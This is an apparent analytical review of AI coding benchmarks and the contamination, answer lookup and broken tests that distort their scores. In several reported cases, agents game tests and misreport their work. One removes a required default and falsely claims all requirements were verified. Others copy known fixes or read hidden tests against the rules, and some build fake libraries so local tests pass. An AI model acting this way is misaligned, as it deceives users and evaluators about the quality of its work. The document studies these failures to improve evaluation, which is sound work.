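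Some violations don't involve lookup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give a version setting in the Flipt project a default value of "1.0". When this made existing tests fail, the model removed the default and reported that it had verified all the requirements. Its solution passed because the hidden tests didn't check the default. In another run, an agent edited a test file after the user said that no test changes were necessary. The judge labeled that run unearned, but not a violation.

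A simple program first searched each transcript for warning signs, such as visits to outside websites or access to the project's history. A language model then chose a label, and a second one looked for reasons to overturn it. If the two disagreed, a third model made the final decision. This changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

To check the method, two of the researchers independently labeled 39 runs. They agreed on 34 (87%) when they only had to separate legitimate from unearned passes, and on 31 (79%) when they used all three labels. The same researcher was harsher in every disagreement.

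The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.25 with two labels and 0.54 with three. The two-label value is low because nearly all the sampled runs got the same label, so the two researchers would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance, only slightly less than the 87% they reached.

The AI judges gave the same label as the humans on all 31 runs where the humans agreed, which is reassuring about the clear cases. It is little evidence of how well the judges labeled the other eight, where the humans disagreed, and the 39 runs together are about 1% of the audit.

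For the comparison between models, a task counts as a violation if any of the model's passing attempts on it was one. The rates on SWE-bench Pro varied enormously:

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
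| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

Luo and colleagues warn against reading the rates as evidence that each company's models became much more willing to cheat and then suddenly improved. They used stored runs, with whatever access each run happened to have. An agent can't copy a fix from the project's history if the evaluator has removed it. Most of the decline in the two newest models was in copying known answers, which we would also expect if those models had less access. The paper can't separate that explanation from a change in the models.

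Fable 5's results suggest that how often it cheats depends a lot on opportunity. Its violation rate was 73% on SWE-bench Pro but no more than 10% on any of the other four benchmarks. It was zero on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of online tools. If the rate depended only on the model's tendency to cheat, it would be unlikely to vary this much between tests.

Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while the other five models had one. If each of three passing attempts had an independent 9% chance of being a violation, about 24% of the tasks would contain at least one. With a single attempt per task, Opus 4.7 might have had a much lower rate, which would make the increase to Fable 5 look even steeper.

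The rates are also subject to a selection effect, because they include only tasks that the models passed. If a newer model stops copying and then fails a task, that task drops out of its rate. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks in its sample, while Fable 5.1 passed only 36. Luo and colleagues recalculated Fable 5's rate on just those 36 tasks and got 67%, so selection explains about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

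The tasks for the OpenAI models are very unlikely to be a typical sample either, since GPT-5.1 Codex, a 2025 model, passed all 104 of them. The judges considered 29 of those passes unearned but did not count them as violations. The table therefore shows a violation rate of only 2% for this model, although the judges rejected 30% of its passes in total.

Scale has a stake in these findings. It created SWE-bench Pro, and it sells evaluation services and data. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's blog, Fenkell (2026) describes the data used to train and test leading models as a strategic asset and refers to the labs that commission it. Scale therefore judges models from an industry it sells to, and Meta, which also builds models, owns 49% of the company. The paper mainly recommends continual auditing and repair of benchmarks, which would create more work of the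 kind Scale does. An audit by someone without these ties would be welcome, though the ties don't make the counts wrong.

### Broken tasks and the value of a copied answer

In July 2026, OpenAI published the audit behind its estimate that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

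OpenAI found narrow and wide tests, as it had in SWE-bench Verified. Some task descriptions also pointed the agent toward the wrong behavior. Other tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered these weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI investigators did in 4.1%.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that companies trust scores too much when choosing tools, and proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

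These flaws also affect what we can conclude from Cursor's study. A copied fix, like a remembered one, supplies details that the task leaves out, so looking up the answer may be the only reliable way to pass an unfair test.

Dan and colleagues describe a task of this kind from vuls, a program that scans computers for security problems. The agent had to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the agent could use its folder's name instead, such as `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample` because the original fix removed the `.app` ending, but the instructions didn't mention this. Agents that followed the instructions reported `Sample.app` and failed, while an agent that had copied the original fix would have passed.

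So when a model fails a task only after the evaluator closes lookup, we can't assume that the model lacked the skill to solve it. Opus 4.8's closed score of 73.0% is very close to the share of tasks that OpenAI's AI-assisted review did not find broken. This may well be a coincidence, since some broken tasks are easy to pass, and a model can sometimes guess a missing detail. Still, the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost probably include a fair number of tasks that no agent could reliably pass by doing good work. No one can count these tasks unless Cursor publishes its results for each task.

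### The repaired benchmark

Scale and Reflection AI, a company that builds AI models, released SWE-Bench Pro V2 to address both the broken tasks and models looking up solutions during the test. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The repaired and removed tasks made up 66% of the original set.

For 223 of the 480 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, so the 66% figure doesn't mean that that many tasks gave wrong results. Some of these files ran a whole project's tests when only a few were relevant, which could exhaust the computer's memory. Another 141 tasks had tests that depended on something the instructions didn't state, as in the vuls example. These tasks are closer to what OpenAI meant by a broken task.

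Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that automated audits had flagged. They required the instructions to state any behavior that a hidden test checks, but not to explain how the original fix achieved it. A second engineer then checked each repair by trying to solve the task from the new instructions, without having seen the old version or the reference solution. Scale kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

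Repairing the instructions made a large difference on tasks with missing information. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired, including 18 that every model setup had failed before the repair. After they added the instruction to remove `.app` in the vuls task, all five systems in that comparison solved it.

V2 also restricts access much more strictly. The agent's environment can reach only the language model over the network, so the package registries that Cursor left open are blocked too. Scale removed the later fixes from each project's history.

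Copies of the answer are easy to miss. On one task from the original benchmark, Luo and colleagues removed the fix from the project's history and confirmed that the agent's earlier method of copying it no longer worked. But a hidden test was still readable elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new runs. They found this only because they let agents attempt the task again.

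With the network closed, some agents that couldn't download a library built a fake version of it outside the project's code. The tests then passed in the agent's environment, but the submitted changes didn't include the fake library and wouldn't have worked for anyone else. V2 therefore applies each agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there, where these solutions fail.

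Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, and the weakest system, Claude Haiku 5.5, 87.2%. Scores on a harder set of 51 tasks ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, so the benchmark can still separate weaker systems from the best ones.

Opus 5 sometimes looked for outside code. In a separate test with network access, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%), and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. In Cursor's study, by contrast, Opus 4.8 Max found a fix online in 57% of runs. The two figures come from different models, prompts and versions of the tasks, so they don't show that Opus 5 is less inclined to look things up. Lookup could raise Opus 5's score by at most 0.6 percentage points, because it already solves 99.4% of the tasks without a network.

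Dan and colleagues list as a limitation that models may still remember the answers, because the projects and their fixes were public before the developers trained the models. V2 keeps every original reference solution and nearly all the hidden tests, so a fix that a model remembers from GitHub should still pass. The clearer instructions remove one advantage of memory, since a model no longer needs to know unstated details such as the missing `.app`, but they don't help an evaluator tell whether the rest of the solution was new.

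Private code would be a better check, because an agent can't find it online and it is much less likely to be in the training data. In Scale's early results, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public tasks to 17.8% on tasks from startups' private code, and GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. Memorization could explain part of the difference, but the private tasks may also be harder.

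## ProgramBench and E2E-SWE: rebuilding existing programs without their code

Outside researchers can rarely get private code, so two benchmarks from Meta take public projects and hide the code from the agent, which must rebuild the whole project without a network connection. ProgramBench gives the agent a working copy of the program to experiment with, while E2E-SWE gives it a written specification. Neither benchmark can hide what a model learned about the project in training, and both teams tried to find out how much that matters.

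### A working program and no source code

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turns 200 open-source programs into tasks. The programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. For each task, the agent gets the program's executable, the compiled file that a computer runs, and the instructions for using it. The agent must then write new source code that behaves the same way, in any programming language, and a script that compiles it.

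The agent can run the executable with any input. If the program converts durations such as "1h30m" into seconds, the agent might type "90" to see whether a number without a unit causes an error. It can't read the executable file, because Yang and colleagues set the file's permissions to prevent that. This rules out decompilers, which turn an executable back into code. In early trials, some agents submitted a small script that ran the original program, so the evaluators now delete any copy of the original before testing.

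Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the hidden tests after exploring each program and its source code. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses a file, changes a single byte of the result and checks that the program detects the damage. The median task has 770 tests. Yang and colleagues removed tests that the original program failed or that a dummy program could pass.

Because the tests only run the finished program, they can't require a particular function name, as the Pylint test in SWE-bench Verified did. They could still use a command that the agent had no reason to try. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command. At least one outside reader disagrees, saying that the tests for seqtk, a tool for handling DNA sequences, use a command called `kfreq` that the agent's documentation doesn't mention. A model that remembered seqtk's source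 code might know about `kfreq` anyway, so here too the omission would favor models that remember the original code.

### From no solved tasks to one

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported results for nine models. A task counted as solved only if the agent's program passed every test, and no model solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

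About a week later, GPT-5.5 solved cmatrix, which fills a terminal window with falling characters. Lieret (2026) reported that it did so at two effort settings, writing in C at one and in Python at the other. In an interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang called cmatrix one of the easiest tasks and guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year to a year and a half.

Models have improved a lot since then, so these early scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. One newer model, Claude Fable 5, has also been hard to score reliably. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The article's chart shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, so a score listed for Fable 5 may really be Opus 4.8's.

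Scores also depend on which programs the evaluators choose. MirrorCode, by Adamczewski and colleagues, also gives the agent documentation and a working program to rebuild. The team published *AI can rebuild entire programs from behavior alone* in June 2026. According to Yang and colleagues, MirrorCode's preliminary version used four programs that the team chose by hand because a human engineer could plausibly rebuild them. ProgramBench accepts any behavior that an agent could observe by running the program, including odd behavior that nobody would think to specify. Choosing programs that a human could plausibly rebuild makes a failure easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether a model that succeeds remembered the program.

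Press (2026), another of ProgramBench's creators, argues that the near-zero scores at launch are evidence against memorization. SWE-bench and ProgramBench both use public code, but he reasons that models would have scored well from the start if they had memorized the answers.

This argument works against the idea that models can recite whole programs perfectly. It is much weaker against partial memory, because a model could remember a great deal about a program and still fail one of 770 tests. If a model had a 99.5% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 only about 2% of the time. Low scores at launch also aren't evidence about later models. Scores on SWE-bench began below 2%, and OpenAI later got leading models to recite some of its fixes.

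The code the models wrote is better evidence for Press's view. Yang and colleagues found that solutions passing at least 75% of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the originals. Solutions from the four models examined most closely had only 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals. A model writing out the original from memory would probably have kept more of its structure. The models may still have remembered some algorithms, or how a program handles some unusual input.

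### Nine judges and an open network

ProgramBench originally allowed network access. In one early run, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the program as tui-journal from its help text, then downloaded the source code from GitHub.

Yang and colleagues gave four models open network access, told them not to look up the source code, and tried to catch any that did. Nine AI judges, three copies each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the commands from each run. A run counted as cheating if at least five of the nine found a violation.

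The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most violations were source code lookup. Some agents copied the project from GitHub, while others installed it with a package manager and read the code that came with it. GPT-5 mini may have had a low rate because it took so few steps, averaging 15 per task in the main test, compared with 475 for Sonnet 4.6.

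For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. If "disagreed" means that the vote wasn't unanimous, even fairly reliable judges could disagree this often. For example, if each of the nine judges is wrong 7% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be wrong on about 48% of tasks, but the majority will almost always be right.

Independent mistakes would hardly ever produce a 5–4 vote, though, and Yang and colleagues found a good number of close votes, especially for Opus 4.6. In these cases the judges seem to have understood the rule differently. For example, when rebuilding handlr, a Rust program, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of several libraries that handlr uses, which were already on the test machine. Five judges called this source code lookup. The other four considered it legitimate because the agent had read other people's libraries and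 never saw handlr's own code.

In another task, Sonnet 4.6 opened the public documentation for codesnap, the program it was rebuilding. Four judges called this a violation and five didn't, so the run counted as clean. Yang told Snorkel AI about a similar dispute over SourceForge, a site that hosts code. Five judges thought looking there broke the rules, and four thought the rules excluded only GitHub.

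More judges wouldn't settle these cases, because the rule is unclear. Programmers often read a library's code to learn how to use it. But if the original program leaves most of its work to that library, an agent that does this has also read a large part of the solution. The agents were sometimes unsure about the rule too. While rebuilding FFmpeg, Sonnet 4.6 was unsure whether it was allowed to download a library stored in the same GitHub project as FFmpeg.

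Yang and colleagues blocked the network completely. Yang said he would have liked to let agents find related code and consult language specifications, but he didn't want any doubt about what an improvement in the score meant. The instructions still list the forbidden methods and include a warning that the organizers will post a violator's transcript to "an online wall of shame". The researchers kept this text so that agents wouldn't waste time on methods that can't work.

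As with the lookups that Cursor counted on SWE-bench Pro, the 36% doesn't show how much lookup would have raised the score.

Blocking the network doesn't remove copies of the code already on the machine. In early versions of ProgramBench, the researchers compiled each program in the agent's environment and then deleted the source code, but leftover build files sometimes revealed how the program worked. They now compile each program elsewhere and copy over only the executable. Even so, Ehrenberg (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that the ProgramBench team has seen agents game the benchmark with the internet blocked.

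### Writing the program in another language

An agent without network access can still remember the original code. To make that memory less useful, Yang and colleagues ran a second version of the test in which each model had to use a different programming language from the original. A model that had seen a C program in training couldn't just repeat it if it had to write in Python.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse under the new rule, while all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The other four models hardly changed.

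Results on a single task can vary a lot by chance. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives five results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on one program, Doxygen: 0%, 34%, 18%, 24% and 23% of tests passed. Over 200 tasks, most of this variation should average out. If every task varied as much as Doxygen did, chance would typically shift the difference between two averages by a little over one percentage point. So if the 4.2% improvement is in percentage points, chance is unlikely to explain it, particularly since all three GPT models improved.

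The choice of language is a better explanation. When the models could choose freely, they picked the original's language in exactly half of the runs. In the other half they used a different language, as the new rule requires. Under the rule, the share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models don't choose the best language for a task very well, so the rule may have pushed some of them toward one they write better.

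This makes the lower Opus scores hard to interpret. The rule stops a model from repeating the original text, but it may also force the model to give up a language that suits the program. Either effect could lower the score, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

A stable score doesn't rule out memorization either, because a model can translate code it has memorized. For example, the `duration_seconds` function from earlier collects digits until it reaches a unit letter, and a model that had memorized this method in Python could write the same steps in C or Go. At best, the test shows whether a model depends on the exact text of the original.

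Running the same experiment on unpublished programs would help separate the two effects. Suppose the rule lowered a model's score by six points on public programs and by four on comparable unpublished ones. The model can't have memorized the unpublished programs, so the four-point drop would have to come from the change of language. The other two points lost on public programs could come from memory of the original text.

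### E2E-SWE: building from a specification

In *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with an empty folder and a specification, with no program to run, and has to build a complete project that the evaluator can install. The benchmark appeared in October 2026 and has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, all based on public GitHub projects. A little over half of the tasks are in Python. The median original project has about 7,400 lines of code.

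For each task, an engineer worked with a language model to write the hidden tests first and the specification afterward. The specification has to cover everything the tests check, except behavior that follows from a standard convention. For example, if a test expects an error for a duration without a unit, the specification has to include that rule. An agent working on ProgramBench would have to discover the rule by trying such an input. The test machine already has the libraries the project needs, and the network stays off throughout.

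On E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 67.7%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest, 11.7%, averaged over four runs. As in ProgramBench, a task counts as solved only if every test passes. This is easier on E2E-SWE because the median task has 38 tests, compared with 770 on ProgramBench. A model with a 99.5% chance of passing each test would pass all 38 about 83% of the time. Agents on E2E-SWE are also told what to build, and most of the models tested are newer.

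Ding and colleagues checked whether the tasks were fair by having Opus 5 review the failures from 744 attempts by four models, including Opus 5 itself. In 3.9% of the attempts, it attributed at least one failed test to a problem with the task. Without those failures, 16 more attempts (2.2%) would have passed. Some of Opus 5's judgments may be wrong, but both figures are far below the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI considered broken in SWE-bench Pro. Unstated details are therefore less likely to favor a model that has memorized the original program.

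### Measuring overlap with the original code

Ding and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by measuring how much of each agent's code also appears in the original. Their measure, 12-gram containment, first splits the code into tokens, which are small units such as names, numbers and symbols. It then takes every run of 12 consecutive tokens, moving forward one token at a time. If G₁₂ is the collection of these runs in the generated code and R₁₂ is the collection in the reference code, then

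containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

The numerator counts the runs that appear in both, and the denominator counts all the runs in the generated code. A repeated run counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in both.

Suppose the original project contains this function:

```python
def total(prices, tax):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * (1 + tax)
```

If we count each name, number and symbol as one token and ignore spacing, the function has 22 tokens. That gives 11 runs of 12 consecutive tokens, starting at tokens 1 to 11. If an agent writes exactly the same function, the containment is 11/11, or 100%.

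Now suppose the agent rounds the result and ends with `return round(subtotal * (1 + tax), 2)`. Its version has 27 tokens and therefore 16 runs. The first 15 tokens, up to and including `return`, still match the original and contain four runs. Any later matching stretch is too short to contain a run. The containment is 4/16, or 25%, although most of the function is the same.

If the agent instead copies the original but changes `subtotal` to `amount`, the containment falls to zero, because the name appears as tokens 9 and 16 and every run of 12 tokens includes at least one of them. High containment means that long stretches match exactly, but almost identical code can still score low.

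The measure also divides by the length of the agent's code, not the original's. An agent that reproduced one file from a large project and wrote nothing else could reach 100%. A figure of 60% means 60% of the runs in the agent's code match the original, but the matching code may be a much smaller share of the original project.

Ding and colleagues measured overlap in one run per model. The table shows nine of the 13 models, with their average pass rates from all four runs.

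| Model | Pass rate | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
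| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 31.5% | 0 | 0 |

Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had more than 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Eight of the 13 models never exceeded 50%.

Some overlap is normal, partly because the specification fixes the names that users of the project will need. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks and never had more than 14.4% overlap, so correct code doesn't generally have to look like the original. With the network off, memory is the most likely source of the overlap in the Claude models. Some of the preinstalled libraries may also have contained code from the original project, and one could check the transcripts to see whether an agent had opened such a file.

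### Whether the overlap helped

Ding and colleagues then compared how often each of the three Claude models solved tasks with more than 50% overlap and how often it solved the rest. The solve rate on the high-overlap tasks was 0.6 points lower for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. The researchers conclude that a large overlap by no means guarantees success, and they are right, since Fable 5 must have failed about a third of its high-overlap tasks. In those cases, it may have remembered an older version of the project, or most of the code but not all of it.

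With so few tasks, we can't conclude much about whether memory made success more likely. If we treat each task as one pass or fail, chance would typically shift each of the three differences by about 10 points. All three are therefore consistent with no benefit from memory, and also with a fairly large one.

The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty. A small project built around a familiar algorithm is easy to solve, and a model is likely to write the same code as the original. Opus 5 could therefore appear to benefit from memory when its high-overlap tasks were just easier. If the high-overlap tasks were instead harder than average, Fable 5 might have failed many more of them without memory, even though its solve rate was about the same in both groups.

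The other models' results could help explain why Opus 5 did better on the 25 tasks where it had a high overlap than on the rest. If GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on those 25, they are probably easier. If it didn't, memory would be a more plausible reason. Ding and colleagues have results for both models on every task but don't report this comparison.

We can still roughly estimate how much memory could affect the total score. Opus 5's figures imply that it solved about 19 of its 25 high-overlap tasks. If it would have failed all 19 without memory, its pass rate would drop by about 10 points, to roughly 57%, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be ahead. If memory accounts only for the 9.6-point difference in solve rates, it adds 1.3 points to the total.

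The pass rate rose by 29.3 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. The number of tasks above 50% overlap also rose, from zero to 24, or 12.9% of the benchmark. Even if Opus 4.8 solved all 24 from memory, more than 16 points of the improvement would have to come from other tasks.

These estimates miss some kinds of memory, such as code reproduced under new names or a program's general design. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which describes another test of rebuilding software, reports little exact overlap with the original code and warns that its own measure has a similar limit. The low figures for the GPT models therefore don't show that they remembered less than the Claude models, because they may have remembered just as much and written it in their own style.

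Programs that have never been public would avoid this problem, but they take a lot of work to write. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents reverse-engineer compiled programs that researchers wrote from scratch. The programs average about 17,000 lines and total over 320,000, so there are probably about 19 of them. Writing them, the test system and the software that protects the programs from analysis took more than 5,000 expert hours. The researchers also tried adapting a program from public code, which takes less work, but an agent recovered it in ten minutes for about $2. Agents also solved small new programs almost perfectly, so a hard test needs programs that are both new and large.

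## LiveCodeBench and DeepSWE: new problems with no answer to copy

An evaluator can keep the answer from a model without writing a whole secret program, as long as nobody had published a solution when the model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench takes problems from recent programming contests and scores each model only on those released after its training data ended. DeepSWE consists of original tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark, so no project has ever accepted a solution to them.

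### Scores before and after a cutoff date

LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces are websites that hold regular programming contests. Each problem describes a short program, and hidden tests check the entries. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected 612 problems from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024 and recorded the date of each one. (This is the same Jain who later wrote Cursor's study of SWE-bench Pro.)

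The date matters because every model has a cutoff, the point where its training data ends. Where a company doesn't publish the cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. They can then compare a model's pass rates on problems from before and after the cutoff. The models wrote their code from the problem text alone, without tools, so they couldn't look anything up.

LiveCodeBench found drops in models that are now old, from 2023 and 2024. The largest was in a DeepSeek coding model with a training cutoff at the end of August 2023, which solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems up to its cutoff in January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o also dropped around its cutoff in autumn 2023.

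The zero overstates DeepSeek's decline, because September was probably an unusually bad month. The same model averaged 13.9% on problems from all three sites from September 2023 onward, which is still far below 60%.

A drop like this could also mean that the contests got harder. GPT-4 Turbo is a useful check because its training cutoff was in April 2023, before the first problem in the collection, so every problem was new to it. Its scores didn't change much from month to month. If LeetCode had suddenly become much harder in September, GPT-4 Turbo should have done worse too.

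A made-up example shows how to use such a comparison. Model A's training data covers the older problems, and it scores 50% on those and 30% on the newer ones. Model B's covers neither, and it scores 40% and 36%. Harder problems would then explain about 4 points of A's drop, and contamination the rest:

(50 − 30) − (40 − 36) = 16 points

This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores equally. But the DeepSeek model was much weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, and a weak model that can only just solve easy problems may lose far more when the problems get slightly harder.

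Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level, even for the models whose scores dropped on LeetCode. Jain and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that people post more LeetCode solutions online, since many companies use LeetCode problems in job interviews.

The samples are also small. A two-month period contains about 40 LeetCode problems, so chance can easily move a pass rate of around 50% by 8 points. Chance can't explain a fall from 60% to almost nothing, but it could explain many smaller changes. The paper also lists one model, Claude-3S, both among those whose scores dropped and among those whose scores didn't.

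### New problems get old

Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard in September, with 90.5%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated. Models solve nearly all the easy problems, and most failures are on the hard ones.

The newest version of LiveCodeBench that Vals AI lists ends in 2025. Claude Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, so none of these problems are new to it. A high score from such a model could reflect memorization, just as it could on any other public benchmark.

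Researchers still use these problems. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (November 2026) tests on 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to April 2025, the same period used in the documentation for a Qwen model released in summer 2025. The problems may have been new to that model but would not be new to one trained in 2026.

Evaluators can move the starting date forward, but this leaves fewer problems. Moving it from May to September 2023 shrank LiveCodeBench's set of code-writing problems from 511 to 349. The newest models, which people most want to compare, always have the fewest valid problems.

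SWE-rebench applies the same approach to real software projects. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) groups it with LiveCodeBench as a benchmark that keeps collecting tasks from after a model's training cutoff. Tasks from real projects are more realistic than contest problems, but maintainers have already fixed these bugs in public, so the evaluator still has to stop the model from looking up the fixes.

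### Tasks that no project has solved

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the tasks were "written from scratch and never upstreamed", meaning nobody submitted the solutions to the projects. So an agent that searches a project's later versions should find nothing to copy.

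*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives an example from ABS, a small programming language. ABS lets a programmer take part of a text or list by giving a start and an end. The task is to add a third number, the step. Python already has this feature, and there it works like this:

```python
"abcdef"[0:6:2]   # returns "ace", every second letter
```

The agent has to change the program that runs ABS code so that the same notation works there.

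Many DeepSWE tasks are large. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the reference solutions add an average of 668 lines across seven files, compared with 120 lines across five files in SWE-bench Pro. DeepSWE's instructions are less than half as long as SWE-bench Pro's.

For each task, a person wrote a program that checks how the finished code behaves. The names the agent gives its functions shouldn't matter, so a correct solution is less likely to fail the way the Pylint repairs did in SWE-bench Verified. The agents have no internet access, and their copy of the project contains no later changes. All models on Datacurve's leaderboard use the same simple harness, and each setup attempts every task four times. A revised version, DeepSWE v1.1, checks the agent's changes in a clean copy of the environment.

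When DeepSWE launched, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved nothing, although it had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat takes this as a sign that easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks had inflated some models' scores. That may be right, but DeepSWE's solutions also need more than five times as much code as SWE-bench Pro's.

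The instructions also differ. Agents on SWE-bench Pro are told not to modify any tests. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in over 80% of DeepSWE runs, but in 28% and 18% of SWE-bench Pro runs, respectively. To measure how much a task's newness affects results, an evaluator would need to compare old and new tasks of similar size with the same instructions.

Vrdoljak and colleagues later found four models nearly tied at the top of the leaderboard, with scores between 71.4% and 72.3%: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One task is worth almost 0.9 points, so the highest and lowest of the four differ by about one task.

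Companies have reported higher scores for some other models. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* page lists 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder, 77.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Their setups vary, and the same model can get different results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 74.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at least 1.9 points more than the leaderboard figure that Vrdoljak and colleagues cite. A lead of a point or two is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

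### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Datacurve also compared the grading of DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro. It picked 30 random tasks from each and ran ten model setups three times on every task, for about 900 runs per benchmark. An AI judge then decided whether each solution met the task's requirements.

| Disagreement with the AI judge | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accepted a wrong solution | 8.5% | 0.3% |
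| Tests rejected a correct solution | 24% | 1.1% |

VentureBeat adds the two SWE-bench Pro figures together and reports that about a third of the verdicts were wrong. That is close to OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the similarity is partly luck, because Datacurve counted runs and OpenAI counted tasks. A task with a narrow test can still grade most runs correctly if most agents happen to choose the expected function name. Both audits show that the benchmark has serious grading problems.

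Datacurve has an interest in showing that its own benchmark is better, and no human reviewed the judge's verdicts. But it published the tasks, the harness and the full record of every run, so outsiders can check the result.

The audit also found agents copying fixes from the project history on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the reviewed runs. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it.

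The figure for Opus 4.6 is surprising because in Cursor's study, the same model lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro after Cursor blocked lookup. Perhaps Opus 4.6 mostly copied fixes that it could have written itself. Or the model may have copied less in Cursor's runs, since the two studies used different harnesses and Datacurve looked at only 30 tasks.

### Public tasks and private tasks

Publishing DeepSWE made it easier to check, but it also made the tasks available as training data. Models released later in 2026 may have been trained on them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, added DeepSWE to its coding index in June and replaced it in October. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives no reason for the change, but the replacement, FrontierCode, uses tasks that are not public.

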